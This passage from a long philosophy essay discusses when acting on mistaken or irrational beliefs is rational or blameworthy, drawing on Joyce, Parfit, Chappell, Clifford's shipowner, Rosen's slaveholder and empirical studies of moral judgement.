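In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), Richard Joyce imagined a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. You have believed this for years, and then you discover that somebody once slipped you the pill. Joyce thinks you should stop trusting the belief until you find independent evidence. The discovery doesn't show that the belief is false, and in fact it is true, but the pill would have made you believe it even if Napoleon had won. Joyce asked whether learning that moral beliefs come from evolution should undermine them in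 the same way.

Whether you can reasonably keep a belief that a pill gave you depends on how the belief's source is connected with the truth. If you learned that the pill's makers check every claim carefully and sell only true beliefs, you could reasonably keep yours, like the woman at the party who knows that her beliefs about fish came from an expert.

Learning that a pill caused your belief is also different from not knowing where the belief came from. Suppose that people who learned about Waterloo in the ordinary way are right 98 per cent of the time, and that half of the pills make people believe Napoleon won while the other half make them believe he lost. Suppose also that you have no evidence about who won apart from your own belief, so you begin at even odds. You then notice that you believe Napoleon lost. How much your belief should count as evidence depends on what you know about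 pills.

| What you know about your belief | Reasonable credence that Napoleon lost |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody takes such pills | 0.98 |
| One person in ten has taken one, and you don't know whether you have | 0.93 |
| You have taken one | 0.5 |

If you don't know where your belief about a battle came from, you can still rely on the fact that most such beliefs have ordinary sources, as the patient with the planted belief about Hannibal could. Once you know that you took the pill, that fact no longer helps you, and you should go back to whatever confidence your other evidence supports. In real life that would be well above 0.5, because you could remember museums, films and Waterloo Station.

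The simplest form of the source account has trouble explaining this case. The pill caused your belief years ago, so if a bad cause were enough to make a belief irrational, yours would have been irrational all along. It seems more natural to say that it became irrational only if you kept it after finding out about the pill. An internalist can easily explain why, because you didn't have that information before.

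Unlike Joyce's pill, psilocybin doesn't produce one fixed belief regardless of the facts. The woman who noticed her resentment of her brother drew partly on her own memories. Learning that psilocybin was involved gives her a reason to check those memories, but not necessarily to give up the belief. The same discovery would do far more to undermine a belief that rests only on the feeling of certainty.

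### On the balcony and in the cockpit

Suppose the man on LSQ jumps from the balcony and injures somebody below. Jumping makes sense given what he believes, though not if he remembers taking the drug and can still reason about it. If someone slipped it into his drink and he had no idea, it is hard to blame him for anything. If he swallowed it knowingly and didn't lock the door, he is to blame for that earlier carelessness even if he could no longer help himself on the balcony. (The criminal law has its own rules about voluntary intoxication.)

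What the pilot should do is clearer than whether his belief is reasonable. Even if he can reasonably remain 90 per cent sure that he has enough fuel, a one-in-ten chance of running out is reason enough to land at the nearer airfield. If he flies on with passengers, they have a complaint against him even if they land safely. He is more to blame if his brain was getting enough oxygen, because a pilot whose reasoning has failed may be unable to appreciate the warning.

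## Acting on an irrational belief: Parfit's smoker

When Carl knocks his neighbour down and the man on LSQ jumps from his balcony, each acts in a way that makes sense given his beliefs but not given his evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's beliefs or evidence determine if an act is rational. The English philosopher Derek Parfit thought beliefs do, even when they are irrational. The philosopher Richard Chappell has argued that an irrational belief makes the act irrational too.

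### The hotel and the snake

In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit supposes that he falsely believes his hotel is on fire. It may then be rational for him to jump into the canal, though he has no reason to jump and only thinks he has one. If the canal is frozen and he hasn't noticed, he has a reason not to jump, but a fact he doesn't know about can't influence him.

Kiesewetter (2012), in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, quotes a similar example from Parfit's later book *On What Matters*. You believe you can escape a poisonous snake only by running away, but in fact you will survive only if you stand still. Parfit says you ought rationally to run, although you have no reason to run and a decisive reason not to.

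Parfit holds that reasons are facts that count in favour of doing, wanting or believing something, and that people can have reasons they don't know about. For example, he might not know that walnuts would kill him (*What We Could Rationally Will*, 2002), just as Lois didn't know about the salmonella in her fish. An apparent reason is a belief that would give the person a reason if it were true. The hotel guest has an apparent reason to jump but no real one. Parfit thinks that people are rational insofar as they respond to their reasons or apparent reasons.

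They can do this without thinking about reasons. *What Apparent Reasons Appear To Be* quotes Parfit's remark that young children, dogs and cats respond to reasons although they lack the concept of a reason. A child running from an apparent fire only has to believe that there is a fire.

### Smoking for one's health

The hotel and snake cases are easy to accept, partly because we naturally assume these people had some grounds for their beliefs. Parfit's smoker has hardly any grounds for his. He doesn't enjoy smoking and wants to do it only to protect his health. He thinks the fact that his neighbour smoked until the age of 100 outweighs all the well-known evidence that smoking kills.

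Parfit agrees that the smoker's belief is irrational, but he thinks the desire to smoke is rational, because smoking would be worth doing if it did protect the man's health. He says the same about acts in *On What Matters*, where he counts an act as rational if the beliefs behind it would, if true, give the person sufficient reason for it. By this test, the man's smoking is rational even though it rests on an irrational belief.

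Parfit supports this with the opposite case. Suppose someone rationally believes that smoking will damage his health, and wants to smoke for that very reason. If a rational belief were enough to make a desire rational, this desire would be rational, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that whether a desire is rational depends on what the person believes, not on whether the belief is rational. But the example shows only that a rational belief isn't enough, not that it is unnecessary. A critic could require both that the belief, if true, would favour smoking and that the smoker has good grounds for it.

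Parfit makes an exception for beliefs about what is worth wanting or doing. He imagines a man who would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than mild pain on any other day. If the man thinks that Tuesday's agony won't be real, his preference is rational on Parfit's view, however silly the belief. If he knows that the agony will be real but believes that pain on Tuesdays doesn't matter, both the belief and the preference are irrational.

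Evidence that something will hurt is quite different from a reason to avoid being hurt, so a person can respond well to one and badly to the other. But someone who believes that pain is worth avoiding, and wants to avoid it, is responding to the same reason in two ways. Parfit therefore makes an exception for this kind of belief. He thinks that when it is irrational, it can make a desire irrational too.

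### Chappell's objection

Chappell thinks that ordinary false beliefs about the world can do this too. He first appeals to a principle of rational transmission, which says that an act is irrational for you if you rationally ought to believe that it would be. The smoker's evidence shows that smoking is dangerous, so he ought to believe that he has no reason to smoke and that smoking would be irrational. The principle then implies that smoking is irrational for him.

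A defender of Parfit could accept only a weaker principle, on which the act is irrational if the person has the belief he ought to have. The smoker lacks that belief, so the principle doesn't apply to him. Chappell replies that smoking is then consistent with the man's irrational beliefs, but that this doesn't make it sensible.

The defender could also question an earlier step. According to Parfit, people can rationally do what they have no reason to do, as the hotel guest does when he jumps. So even if the smoker ought to believe he has no reason to smoke, it doesn't follow that he ought to think smoking irrational for someone with his beliefs. The principle will probably convince only people who already judge acts by the evidence.

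Chappell's comparison with inferred beliefs is harder to reject. Suppose the smoker concludes that doctors who tell their patients to quit are shortening their lives. This conclusion follows from what he already believes, so he has made no new mistake. But it is as badly supported as the belief he started from, and Parfit accepts that it is irrational because that belief is. Chappell sees no good reason to treat lighting a cigarette differently.

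Chappell then changes the example so that the evidence is misleading and smoking really is good for people. Parfit had suggested that when irrational beliefs like the smoker's are false, we should say only that the person has no reason to act as he does. But this lucky smoker does have a reason to smoke, so Parfit can still criticize his belief but not his smoking. Chappell thinks the smoking is still foolish, because all the smoker's evidence suggested that it would harm him.

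Parfit also said that the smoker is being irrational when he wants to smoke, though the irrationality is in his belief. Chappell finds this too weak. If the man forms the desire during dinner, he is also being irrational while he eats, but nobody would say that he is irrational for eating. His irrational belief explains why he wants to smoke, but not why he eats.

### Where the mistake is

Philosophers call rationality in belief epistemic, and rationality in desire and action practical. Chappell's *Parfit on Epistemic and Practical Rationality* (2009) quotes Parfit's reason for distinguishing the two. Parfit wrote that it would be misleading to call the smoker's act practically irrational, because the smoker's only mistake is failing to respond to his reasons against the belief. It would also be misleading to call the act epistemically irrational, because he doesn't make that mistake by smoking.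 Parfit preferred to call an act irrational only when the person fails to respond to clear and decisive practical reasons, or apparent reasons, against it.

Chappell answers that the smoker does this. The danger to his health is a decisive practical reason not to smoke, and his evidence makes that reason clear. If by "clear" Parfit meant that the person must already believe in the danger, he was assuming that only beliefs count and had given no argument against judging the act by the evidence. In *Reasons and Misinformation* (2006), Chappell had defined apparent reasons as whatever the accessible evidence suggests a person's reasons are.

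Chappell thinks Parfit was asking where a person goes wrong. Some people misjudge the facts, as the smoker does, while others know the facts but respond to them perversely, like the man who doesn't mind agony on Tuesdays. The smoker is foolish but cares about the right things. Chappell accepts this distinction, but points out that one mistake can make several things unjustified. The smoker went wrong only in forming his belief, but that mistake makes both the belief and the smoking unjustified.

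Both philosophers agree that the man misjudged the evidence and that, given his belief, smoking is the obvious thing to do. They disagree about whether his smoking is irrational. Ordinary usage bears on this, because Parfit said that he was using "irrational" in its ordinary sense, for people and acts that deserve criticism such as "foolish" or "stupid". Most people would call it stupid to take up smoking for one's health, so Chappell seems right about the ordinary sense. Parfit's distinction is still useful because it separates the smoker, who needs to learn about lung cancer, from the man with the odd attitude to Tuesdays, who already knows all the facts.

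One of Kiesewetter's objections also seems to favour Chappell. Parfit held that merely apparent reasons don't count in favour of anything. Kiesewetter asks why they should then matter when people decide what to do. You would also have reason to run from the snake if a stranger's beliefs were true, and nobody thinks you should take that into account. Kiesewetter aims this objection at any account based on apparent reasons, including one that goes by the evidence. But someone who goes by the evidence can at least reply that good evidence is usually a guide to people's real reasons, whereas the neighbour's long life is a very poor guide to whether smoking is healthy.

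### Requiring a reasonable belief

Whiting (2014), in *Keep Things in Perspective*, agrees with Chappell on this point. Like Parfit, Whiting holds that whether an act is rational depends on the person's perspective, but Whiting thinks a belief helps to make an act rational only if the belief is itself rational.

In one of Whiting's examples, Holly has heard forecasts of snow and sees what looks like snow outside her window, so she puts on winter clothes. In fact the day is warm, and she is looking at falling blossom. Dressing warmly is rational for her, although she has no real reason to do it. If her belief that it was snowing came only from wishful thinking or a "crazed conviction", dressing warmly would not be rational. By Parfit's test, it is rational in both versions.

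Whiting's requirement avoids the awkward difference between acts and inferred beliefs. The opposite view, which Whiting attributes to the philosopher Mark Schroeder, also avoids it. On that view, even an irrational belief can give someone an apparent reason for a further belief. Schroeder's view is consistent, but it makes apparent reasons for beliefs too easy to acquire. The smoker's confidence in cigarettes would give him an apparent reason to believe that his doctor is shortening lives. Whiting doesn't claim to have refuted Parfit or Schroeder, and mostly takes the requirement for granted.

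Comesaña's argument that your false belief about your friend was rational because your trip to the movies was relies on a similar requirement, that rational action presupposes rational belief. Fernández-Vargas (2024) reports that Comesaña calls this "Fumerton's principle". Parfit has to reject it. On his view the trip is rational whether or not the belief is, so we can't infer anything about the belief's rationality from the trip's. Anyone who wants to use Comesaña's argument to defend deceived people therefore has to agree with Chappell about the smoker.

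### A stranger at the bus stop

Suppose a man at a bus stop is certain that a stranger walking towards him is about to kill him. He can't escape, so he hits the stranger with a bottle. The stranger meant no harm, but the man's false belief didn't come from faulty reasoning.

If a hoaxer had given the stranger a realistic knife and told him to shout threats, Parfit and Chappell would agree that the man's belief fits his evidence and that it is rational for him to hit the stranger, although he has no real reason to do it.

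Parfit and Chappell disagree if a surgeon planted the man's conviction that the stranger is about to kill him, and the stranger is only carrying shopping. Parfit judges beliefs by the available evidence, so he would call this one irrational. But he would call the blow rational, because the man would have sufficient reason to hit the stranger if the belief were true. Chappell would call the blow irrational too, since nothing in the man's evidence suggests any danger. Whiting's requirement also makes the blow irrational if beliefs have to fit the evidence to be rational.

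However, an act can inherit irrationality only from an irrational belief. On the narrow form of the reasoning-failure account, the planted belief isn't irrational, any more than Carl's was. Someone who combined that account with Chappell's principle would have no grounds for calling the blow irrational, and would come close to Parfit's verdict for a different reason. To reach Chappell's verdict, they would also need the evidence account or some other reason to fault the belief.

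Parfit and Chappell would agree again if the man could step onto a bus that was about to leave. Even if the stranger were a killer, attacking him would be a needless risk, so the man's belief wouldn't give him sufficient reason to do it. They would also agree if the surgeon had planted a belief about reasons, such as the belief that anyone who stares at you deserves to be hit. This belief falls under Parfit's exception, so acting on it is irrational even on his view.

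The man's certainty matters because, as Kiesewetter points out, Parfit's test fails when people know they lack some of the facts. Kiesewetter shows this with one of Parfit's own examples. Floodwater is rising, and 100 miners are in one of two shafts, but the rescuers don't know which. Flooding one shaft gives an even chance of saving everyone or killing everyone, while flooding both is sure to save 90. The rescuers should obviously flood both. But everything they believe is true, and their real reasons favour flooding the empty shaft. Asking what they would have reason to do if their beliefs were true therefore gives the wrong answer.

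If the man at the bus stop had only a credence of 0.5 that the stranger would attack, he would likewise have to weigh the danger to himself against the chance of injuring someone harmless. He doesn't have to weigh them because the surgeon has made him certain. On Parfit's view, he then acts rationally only because he is far more certain than he is entitled to be. This result is uncomfortable, although Parfit could reply that it is so only because we are thinking about how bad the belief is.

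Neither view settles whether the man is to blame. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Rationality, Appearances, and Apparent Facts*, notes that criticizing people as irrational need not be a moral judgement. Suppose the smoker gives cigarettes to his young son to keep him healthy. On Parfit's test this may be rational, but he is surely to blame if he has dismissed every warning. The man at the bus stop acts irrationally on Chappell's view, but like Carl he may have had no chance to question what the surgeon planted. A court would apply its own rules about mistaken self-defence.

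## Blame for an honest mistake: the shipowner and the slaveholder

A surgeon planted the false belief in the man at the bus stop, who did nothing to bring it about. Other people help cause their own mistaken beliefs. The best-known example is in *The Ethics of Belief*, an 1877 essay by the English mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford.

A shipowner is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old, was not very well built, and has often needed repairs. He has begun to doubt that it is seaworthy and thinks he should perhaps have it overhauled, though this would be expensive. Before it sails, he talks himself out of these doubts by telling himself that it has come home safely from many voyages, and that Providence will surely protect so many families looking for a better life. He becomes sincerely convinced that the ship is safe and watches it leave without worry. It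 sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

Clifford held the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths. His sincerity was no defence, because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford added that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, though nobody would have found out.

### The belief, the inquiry and the voyage

We could blame the shipowner for what he believed, for how he came to believe it, or for sending the ship to sea. Clifford's shipowner seems to be at fault in all three ways, but other shipowners might not be.

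Suppose a second owner is afraid of what a surveyor would tell him, so he avoids surveyors and spends his evenings with captains who admire the ship. By the day she sails, nearly everything he has heard suggests that she is sound. Bergman gives a similar example in *Internalism and Culpable Irrationality*, of someone who avoids signs of a partner's infidelity and seeks out signs of faithfulness. When such people form their belief, they may be responding normally to the evidence they have. If the second owner has forgotten why he avoided surveyors, the evidence account may even count his belief as rational, but he is still to blame for how he reached it.

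Clifford considered the objection that the shipowner was wrong only to send the ship out, not to believe she was sound. Even a man who is certain of his ship can have her inspected, and should, because other people's lives depend on it. Clifford agreed, since someone who can't help what he believes can still choose what he does. But he thought the belief was wrong too, partly because a man who is already convinced will not inspect the ship fairly. He concluded that it is always wrong, for anyone, to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

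Clifford meant that believing something without enough evidence is morally wrong. Brown (2018), in *What is epistemic blame?*, reports that most epistemologists now reject this. It does seem too strong, since someone who feels sure on a hunch that it will rain on Saturday has wronged nobody. But Clifford was right that such a belief can be morally wrong when it concerns other people's safety.

A third owner hires a good surveyor, pays for every repair the surveyor recommends, and sends the ship out with a crack in the hull that no ordinary inspection would find. This ship sinks too. The owner's belief that it was seaworthy was false, but it fitted his evidence and he reached it carefully. Sending the ship was rational by both Parfit's test and Chappell's, and nobody should blame him. He may still feel dreadful, as a careful driver might after injuring a pedestrian through no fault of their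 own. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, uses Bernard Williams's term "agent regret" for the driver's feeling.

The third owner did not have to do everything he possibly could. Rosen describes a walker, Ed, who unknowingly trespasses on private land. Ed is to blame if he carelessly walked past clear signs, but not if he looked out for signs and somehow missed them, even though he could have checked the municipal property records first. The standard is what a person of ordinary prudence would do, and it rises with the stakes. Rosen thinks an expert trusted with a dangerous decision may be at fault for not knowing something very hard to find out.

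### Rosen's regress

So the third owner's ignorance excuses him, while Clifford's owner is to blame for his ignorance and therefore has no excuse. Gideon Rosen later argued that this ordinary way of thinking leads to a startling conclusion, which is that we can never be confident that anyone is to blame for anything. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, sets out the argument in ten steps. A shorter version goes like this:

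1. A person can be to blame for a wrong act because of the act itself, or only because they are to blame for something earlier that led to it. Rosen calls these original and derivative responsibility.
2. People who don't know that they ought not to do something are not originally responsible for doing it. They are to blame only if they are to blame for their ignorance.
3. Nobody is originally responsible for being ignorant, because people don't choose their beliefs. They are to blame for it only if they are to blame for an earlier failure to take reasonable precautions, such as asking questions, keeping notes or stopping to think.
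4. When they failed to take those precautions, either they knew that they ought to take them or they didn't. If they didn't, steps 2 and 3 apply again.
5. So people are to blame only if the chain ends in something they did while knowing that they ought not to do it.
6. We can never be confident that the chain ends in this way.
7. So we can never be confident that anyone is to blame.

Unlike older arguments against responsibility, this one doesn't assume that earlier causes determine everything we do. It also applies to some familiar cases. In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Harman (2011) discusses Rosen's example of a surgeon who forgets to double-check a patient's chart and orders type A blood for a patient with type B. She didn't know the blood was wrong or realize she was failing to check. Rosen thinks she is blameless unless she had earlier ignored a known tendency to forget such things.

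Step 6 is the weakest. Acting against one's own better judgement is called akrasia, and Rosen doubts that anyone can reliably tell it from a last-minute change of mind. FitzPatrick mentions Eric Poehlman, a scientist at the University of Vermont who altered his data. Poehlman told a court that altering the data had come to seem right, because people in his laboratory depended on him for their salaries. If that was true, he wasn't acting against his judgement. But FitzPatrick thinks we can often rule out such stories. When he eats a third helping of ice cream in a week, for example, he knows as he eats it that he shouldn't. People who feel guilty during the act, or try to hide it, usually know that they are doing wrong.

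Even without step 6, the argument shows that no one is to blame unless they knowingly did wrong at some point in the past. Clifford's shipowner may then be innocent. Perhaps he began to think that he ought to have the ship overhauled, wavered when he remembered the cost, and no longer thought an overhaul necessary by the time he let the matter drop. He never did anything that he believed, at the time, he ought not to do. This is hard to accept, because Clifford blamed him precisely for changing his mind to save money.

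### The slaveholder

The argument has its greatest effect on people who are wrong about morality itself. *Culpability and Ignorance* (Rosen, 2003) extends the principle about ignorance from factual mistakes to moral ones. Rosen's best-known example is an ancient slaveholder, a Sumerian lord in his 1999 notes and a Hittite one in the 2003 paper. The lord buys and sells people whom soldiers have captured or who have failed to pay their debts, makes them work for nothing, and separates families when it suits him. He knows that they are people like him and that slavery is a terrible misfortune, but it has never occurred to him, or to anyone he has heard of, that owning slaves is wrong.

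Rosen has no doubt that keeping slaves is wrong. But he thinks the lord may have been as thoughtful and concerned to do right as anyone could reasonably expect, and that only a moral genius could have recognized that a practice everyone accepted was wrong. If so, he isn't to blame for his ignorance, and by step 2 he isn't to blame for keeping slaves. Rosen contrasts him with Thomas Jefferson, who had heard the case against slavery.

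A more familiar case is Smith, an American father in 1952 who saves money to send his sons to college but not his daughters. If anyone asked him why, he would say "because they're girls". Rosen thinks Smith treats his daughters unfairly and should apologize when he later realizes it, but that he has a good defence if they blame him.

On a wet afternoon, Bonnie, another of Rosen's characters, elbows aside someone with two small children and takes their taxi. She knows she has no right to it, but she doesn't think other people's rights matter much. She was considerate until recently, when a rare virus rewired her brain, and now she skilfully defends selfishness against every argument from Plato to Kant. Unlike Carl's implant, which changed what he believes about his neighbour, the virus changed what Bonnie thinks is important. Rosen thinks that she too is blameless, and suggests that the ordinary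 causes of bad character may be like the virus.

### Acting in doubt

Harman takes an objection to step 2 from Alexander Guerrero. Suppose Anne puts cyanide in Bill's coffee, blamelessly believing it is sugar. She has an excuse. Now suppose Alice puts a white powder in Bob's coffee with a credence of 0.5 that it is sugar and 0.5 that it is cyanide. Alice doesn't know that she is poisoning Bob either, but she is obviously to blame, however she came to be unsure. So ignorance alone is no excuse. At most, people have an excuse if they falsely believe something that would, if true, make the act permissible. Rosen has since accepted the point about cases like Alice's.

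Harman's view also covers moral uncertainty. A person who suspects that an act is wrong and does it anyway may be to blame for the act itself, even if they did nothing wrong earlier.

This is enough to show that Clifford's shipowner is to blame. By the day of sailing he was convinced that the ship was safe, so he had the kind of false belief that can excuse. But he got that belief by silencing his doubts, and while doing so he still thought that perhaps he ought to have the ship overhauled. At that moment he was like Alice. The chain of blame can therefore end in something he did while in doubt, even if he never knew he was doing wrong.

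It doesn't convict the slaveholder, who never had any doubts.

### What could he have been expected to know?

FitzPatrick suggests that whether someone is to blame for ignorance depends instead on what they could reasonably have been expected to do to avoid it. He discusses Mr Potter, the banker in Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who is happy to ruin poor families and considers this aggressive but permissible business. Potter may have learned his values from an equally ruthless father. But he is well educated and has lived for years in the same town as people who run a lending business decently. Suppose he dismisses their views as naive or "socialist" out of arrogance and complacency, and never seriously considers whether they could be right. FitzPatrick thinks he is then to blame for his ignorance, even if he has never knowingly neglected a duty to think harder.

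As Harman points out, Rosen could reply that an arrogant man believes other people's views aren't worth his time, so he doesn't know he is neglecting anything. Step 2 would then apply again. This keeps Rosen's view consistent, but it makes arrogance an excuse for its own effects. FitzPatrick's test gives a better result here.

It is less clear how many people count as blameworthy under the test. FitzPatrick assumes that someone who thinks carefully about business ethics will not end up agreeing with Potter. Harman calls this view of moral learning wholly implausible, since many people in business have listened to their critics, thought hard, and still reached a mistaken conclusion. The test may also excuse the slaveholder, since FitzPatrick allows that slavery may have been a hard question for someone in Aristotle's circumstances.

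The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams is less forgiving. She points out that people who benefit from a cruel custom have a motive, conscious or not, to avoid examining it. Rosen's lord is blameless partly because Rosen describes him as so reflective. Many real slaveholders may have been more like Clifford's shipowner, except that they never let doubts arise.

### The asymmetry thesis

Harman would blame even a slaveholder who had thought as carefully as anyone could ask. She holds that we have a moral duty to believe the moral truths that bear on what we do. She draws on Nomy Arpaly's idea that people are to blame for an act if it comes from caring too little about what is morally important. In one of Harman's examples, a man from a Mafia family kills a shopkeeper for refusing to pay protection money, sincerely believing that he owes nothing to outsiders. On her view, having that belief is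 itself a way of caring too little about the shopkeeper, so he is to blame for the belief and the killing for the same reason.

Alvarez and Littlejohn (2017) defend a similar view in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*. On this view, which they call the asymmetry thesis, a blameless mistake about the facts excuses people in a way that a mistake about morality does not. "Blameless" here means only that the person has reasoned and inquired properly.

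Alvarez and Littlejohn's best argument is about what people morally ought to care about. Anne could care about Bill as much as anyone could wish and still make her mistake about the sugar. The slaveholder sees a mother crying as he sells her child. Everything that makes the sale wrong is in front of him, and it doesn't move him. Rosen would blame him only if he also thought of the sale as wrong, or had earlier neglected some duty to find out. Alvarez and Littlejohn think this is perverse, because it would then matter more morally whether people respect the label "immoral" than whether they respect each other.

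The most serious objection is that it may be unfair to blame people for missing a truth they could not reasonably be expected to discover. Rosen compares moral truths to Fermat's Last Theorem. In principle anybody could prove the theorem by thought alone, but the great mathematicians who failed to prove it before the 1990s were not at fault. Alvarez and Littlejohn answer that most adults have the capacity and opportunity to learn the morality they need. People who lack the capacity, for instance because of extreme abuse in childhood or an undetected brain abnormality, are not under the obligation to begin with. This is plausible for Smith, who could have asked his daughters what they wanted. It is less plausible for the lord, who had normal abilities but no one to suggest using them on this question. Alvarez and Littlejohn also say that refusing to excuse moral mistakes gives people an incentive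 to find out what is right, but that can't motivate someone who has no idea there is anything to find out.

Bonnie is another awkward case for the asymmetry thesis. Suppose the surgeon who deceived the man at the bus stop plants in a second man the belief that strangers' lives don't matter, and the second man also attacks somebody. According to the thesis, the man at the bus stop has an excuse but the second man may not, although neither had any say in what he came to believe. Alvarez and Littlejohn might call the second man exempt, but like Bonnie he may still be able to reason about morality as well as anyone. Harman could say that he is unlucky, since she accepts that people can be to blame for having become bad through bad luck.

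Part of the disagreement seems to be about what blame is. If blaming the lord means judging that he treated people's suffering as unimportant, he is to blame. If it means judging that he could fairly have been expected to do better, he probably isn't, and it would be strange to be as angry with him as with Jefferson.

### Control over belief

Step 3 of Rosen's argument assumes that people can't be directly to blame for what they believe. If they could be, the chain of blame could end in the belief itself instead of an earlier act. Alston argued in 1988 that they can't be. He imagined an offer of $500 million to believe that the United States is still a British colony. However much he wanted the money, he couldn't form the belief by deciding to.

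Weatherson's *Deontology and Descartes' Demon* explains Alston's position by comparing belief with digestion. Emma eats a meat pie, and her stomach fails to digest it. Her illness is her own fault if she knew that pies made her ill or had ruined her stomach with a bad diet, but not if her stomach just happened to malfunction. Similarly, Alston thinks we can blame people for gathering evidence carelessly or for letting their minds get into a bad state, but not for the beliefs their minds then form from the evidence. On this view, we can still blame Clifford's shipowner for stifling his doubts, but not for the belief that resulted.

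Weatherson has several replies. One is that a person can be in a state voluntarily without having entered it voluntarily. Shane didn't choose to be born in Victoria, Australia, but if he could leave and prefers not to, he is there voluntarily now. Similarly, a belief may be voluntary if we could give it up by coming to doubt it. Another reply is that we shouldn't confuse what people won't do with what they can't do. Most drivers would never run over a pedestrian for no reason, but they still avoid pedestrians freely. Weatherson thinks we have this kind of freedom over beliefs we infer, but not over beliefs we get directly from perception.

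The comparison with Shane is useful but limited, because coming to doubt something is rarely as easy as moving house. Other philosophers deny that blame requires voluntary control. Weatherson mentions Angela Smith's example of forgetting a friend's birthday. Nobody decides to forget, but the friend can reasonably blame you.

Schmidt defends an answer of this kind in *Responsibility for Rationality*. We hold beliefs for reasons, and we often revise them without effort when we get new evidence. Schmidt thinks this responsiveness to reasons makes us directly responsible for our beliefs. We can be responsible for a headache only indirectly, for instance by refusing to take a painkiller, because we don't have headaches for reasons. He also thinks the amount of indirect control a person had can affect how much blame is appropriate, and what kind.

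Brown asks what such blame would consist of. She uses BonJour's character Maud, who, like Samantha, keeps a clairvoyant belief about the President although live television seems to show that it is false. Maud understands how strong this evidence is but dismisses it. Her friends may get annoyed and ask how she can be so stupid. They wouldn't punish her or expect her to feel guilty, but Brown thinks their reaction is still blame, though epistemic rather than moral.

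Blame also depends on whether the person could have done better. Brown describes two people who fall for the same fallacy. One has learned to avoid it and can spot it, while the other has never heard of it and can't see what is wrong. Both hold unjustified beliefs, but only the first is to blame. This is a useful addition to the view that responsibility depends on responding to reasons. It explains why that view doesn't make every irrational believer blameworthy, and why Carl isn't to blame for a belief that the implant keeps in place whatever he learns.

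### Can an internalist blame anyone?

Internalists sometimes argue that people can fairly be blamed for irrational beliefs only if rationality depends on things they can find out by reflection. Bergman thinks this argument fails, and that internalism is false if people can be to blame for irrationality at all.

He illustrates the first point with a visitor to Britain who drives on the right. The visitor is usually to blame, even if he doesn't know the rules. He couldn't have discovered them by reflection, but he could easily have looked them up.

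The second point is more surprising. There seem to be two ways to be to blame for an irrational belief, and Bergman argues that internalism rules out both. Either you don't realize that the belief is irrational, and are to blame for that, or you realize it and form the belief anyway. Internalism here is the view that the facts that make beliefs irrational are always transparent to the believer, meaning that anyone who tries to find out whether such a fact obtains is guaranteed to get the right answer. Bergman sets aside Wedgwood's version of internalism, which doesn't include this guarantee.

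If a person's irrationality is transparent to her, it is hard to see how she could fail to realize it. An internalist might say that she was too lazy to look, just as people often don't bother to add up a long column of figures carefully, though they would almost certainly get the right answer if they did. Bergman replies that nobody goes through their beliefs one by one, as they would a column of figures, and nobody could be expected to. Even a person with only 1,000 beliefs would have 499,500 pairs to compare, and about 166 million groups of three. Instead, people let their minds wander over related subjects and hope to notice any conflict. This process has no definite end, and it isn't guaranteed to work.

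Perhaps she knows that her beliefs contradict each other but doesn't know that this makes them irrational. The philosopher Graham Priest believes that some contradictions are true, and if he is wrong, it isn't because he has neglected the question. An internalist could say that the requirements of rationality aren't transparent, but then people could do their best to be rational and fail through bad luck, which internalism was supposed to rule out. If the requirements are transparent, there should be some way to check them by looking inward, and a careless person might forget to do so. Bergman can't find any such check. Someone who believes that Paris is north of Madrid, and then hears that it is south, feels the conflict at once without consulting any rule.

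That leaves the person who knowingly forms an irrational belief. Bergman thinks that people can be to blame only for what they do in response to what they see as reasons. But someone who knows that a belief would be irrational already sees sufficient reason against it. You would have a practical reason to believe a contradiction if a demon threatened to kill you unless you did. But people can't form beliefs directly in response to threats, any more than Alston could for money. And if you somehow managed it, the threat might well excuse you.

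This is a strong argument against the kind of internalism that Bergman describes, but a more modest internalist can escape it. The repairs and the doubts were already on the mind of Clifford's shipowner, and he turned away from them. He didn't have to search through millions of combinations of beliefs. An internalist could say that people are to blame for their irrationality only when a moment's honest thought would reveal it. This gives up the guarantee that anyone who tries will succeed, but the main reason for being an internalist was that Vicki seems as rational as Norma, and that doesn't depend on any guarantee. An internalist could also accept Bergman's conclusion and say that irrational people are never to blame for being irrational, so Clifford's shipowner is to blame only for what he did.

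### How people judge mistakes

Psychologists have tested some of these ideas on non-philosophers. In a 2010 study, Liane Young, Shaun Nichols and Rebecca Saxe used stories such as one about a father who leaves his small child beside a bath. He has told the child to stay put and believes the child will obey. They varied whether this belief was true and whether the child was harmed. Participants' moral judgements depended more on whether the father's belief was false than on whether the child was harmed. Participants thought false beliefs were less justified than true ones, so they blamed the father more when his belief was false.

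Young and colleagues regarded this as fairly sensible, because people are then blaming the unlucky father for being unreasonable, not just for being unlucky. But he may have had the same grounds for his belief as the lucky father. If people take a belief's being false as a sign that it was unreasonable, they will be unfair to the careful shipowner whose ship sinks.

Later work supports this worry. In 2023 Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń reported ten experiments with 2,043 participants. People who knew an act had ended in harm thought the harm had been more probable beforehand, and so judged the agent more negligent and more to blame. The same year, a team repeated a 1988 experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey in which people rate a decision, such as a doctor's choice to operate, after learning how it turned out. The 692 new participants rated the same decision worse when the patient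 died, and the effect was larger than in the original.

Ordinary people also judge moral ignorance more harshly than Rosen does. In 2010 David Faraci and David Shoemaker asked participants about a case invented by the philosopher Susan Wolf, in which a man called JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, grows up sharing his father's values. Wolf thought it clear that JoJo wasn't responsible for his cruelty, but on the whole the participants disagreed.

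Most people also seem to reject Alston's view of belief. In 2019, Corey Cusimano and Geoffrey Goodwin reported six studies in which participants said that other people have a good deal of intentional control over their mental states. They usually thought people had the most control over their beliefs, less over their desires, and the least over their emotions. The more control they thought someone had over a mental state, the more they blamed the person for it.

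In seven further studies, published in 2020, Cusimano and Goodwin found that people think others can change their beliefs at will more easily than they themselves can. This was true even when the other person was a friend or agreed with them. It seems that when people consider their own beliefs, they think of the evidence and feel that it leaves them no choice, but they don't imagine that others feel the same. Alston asks readers to try to change a belief of their own, so they may find his argument more convincing than if he had asked about their neighbours.

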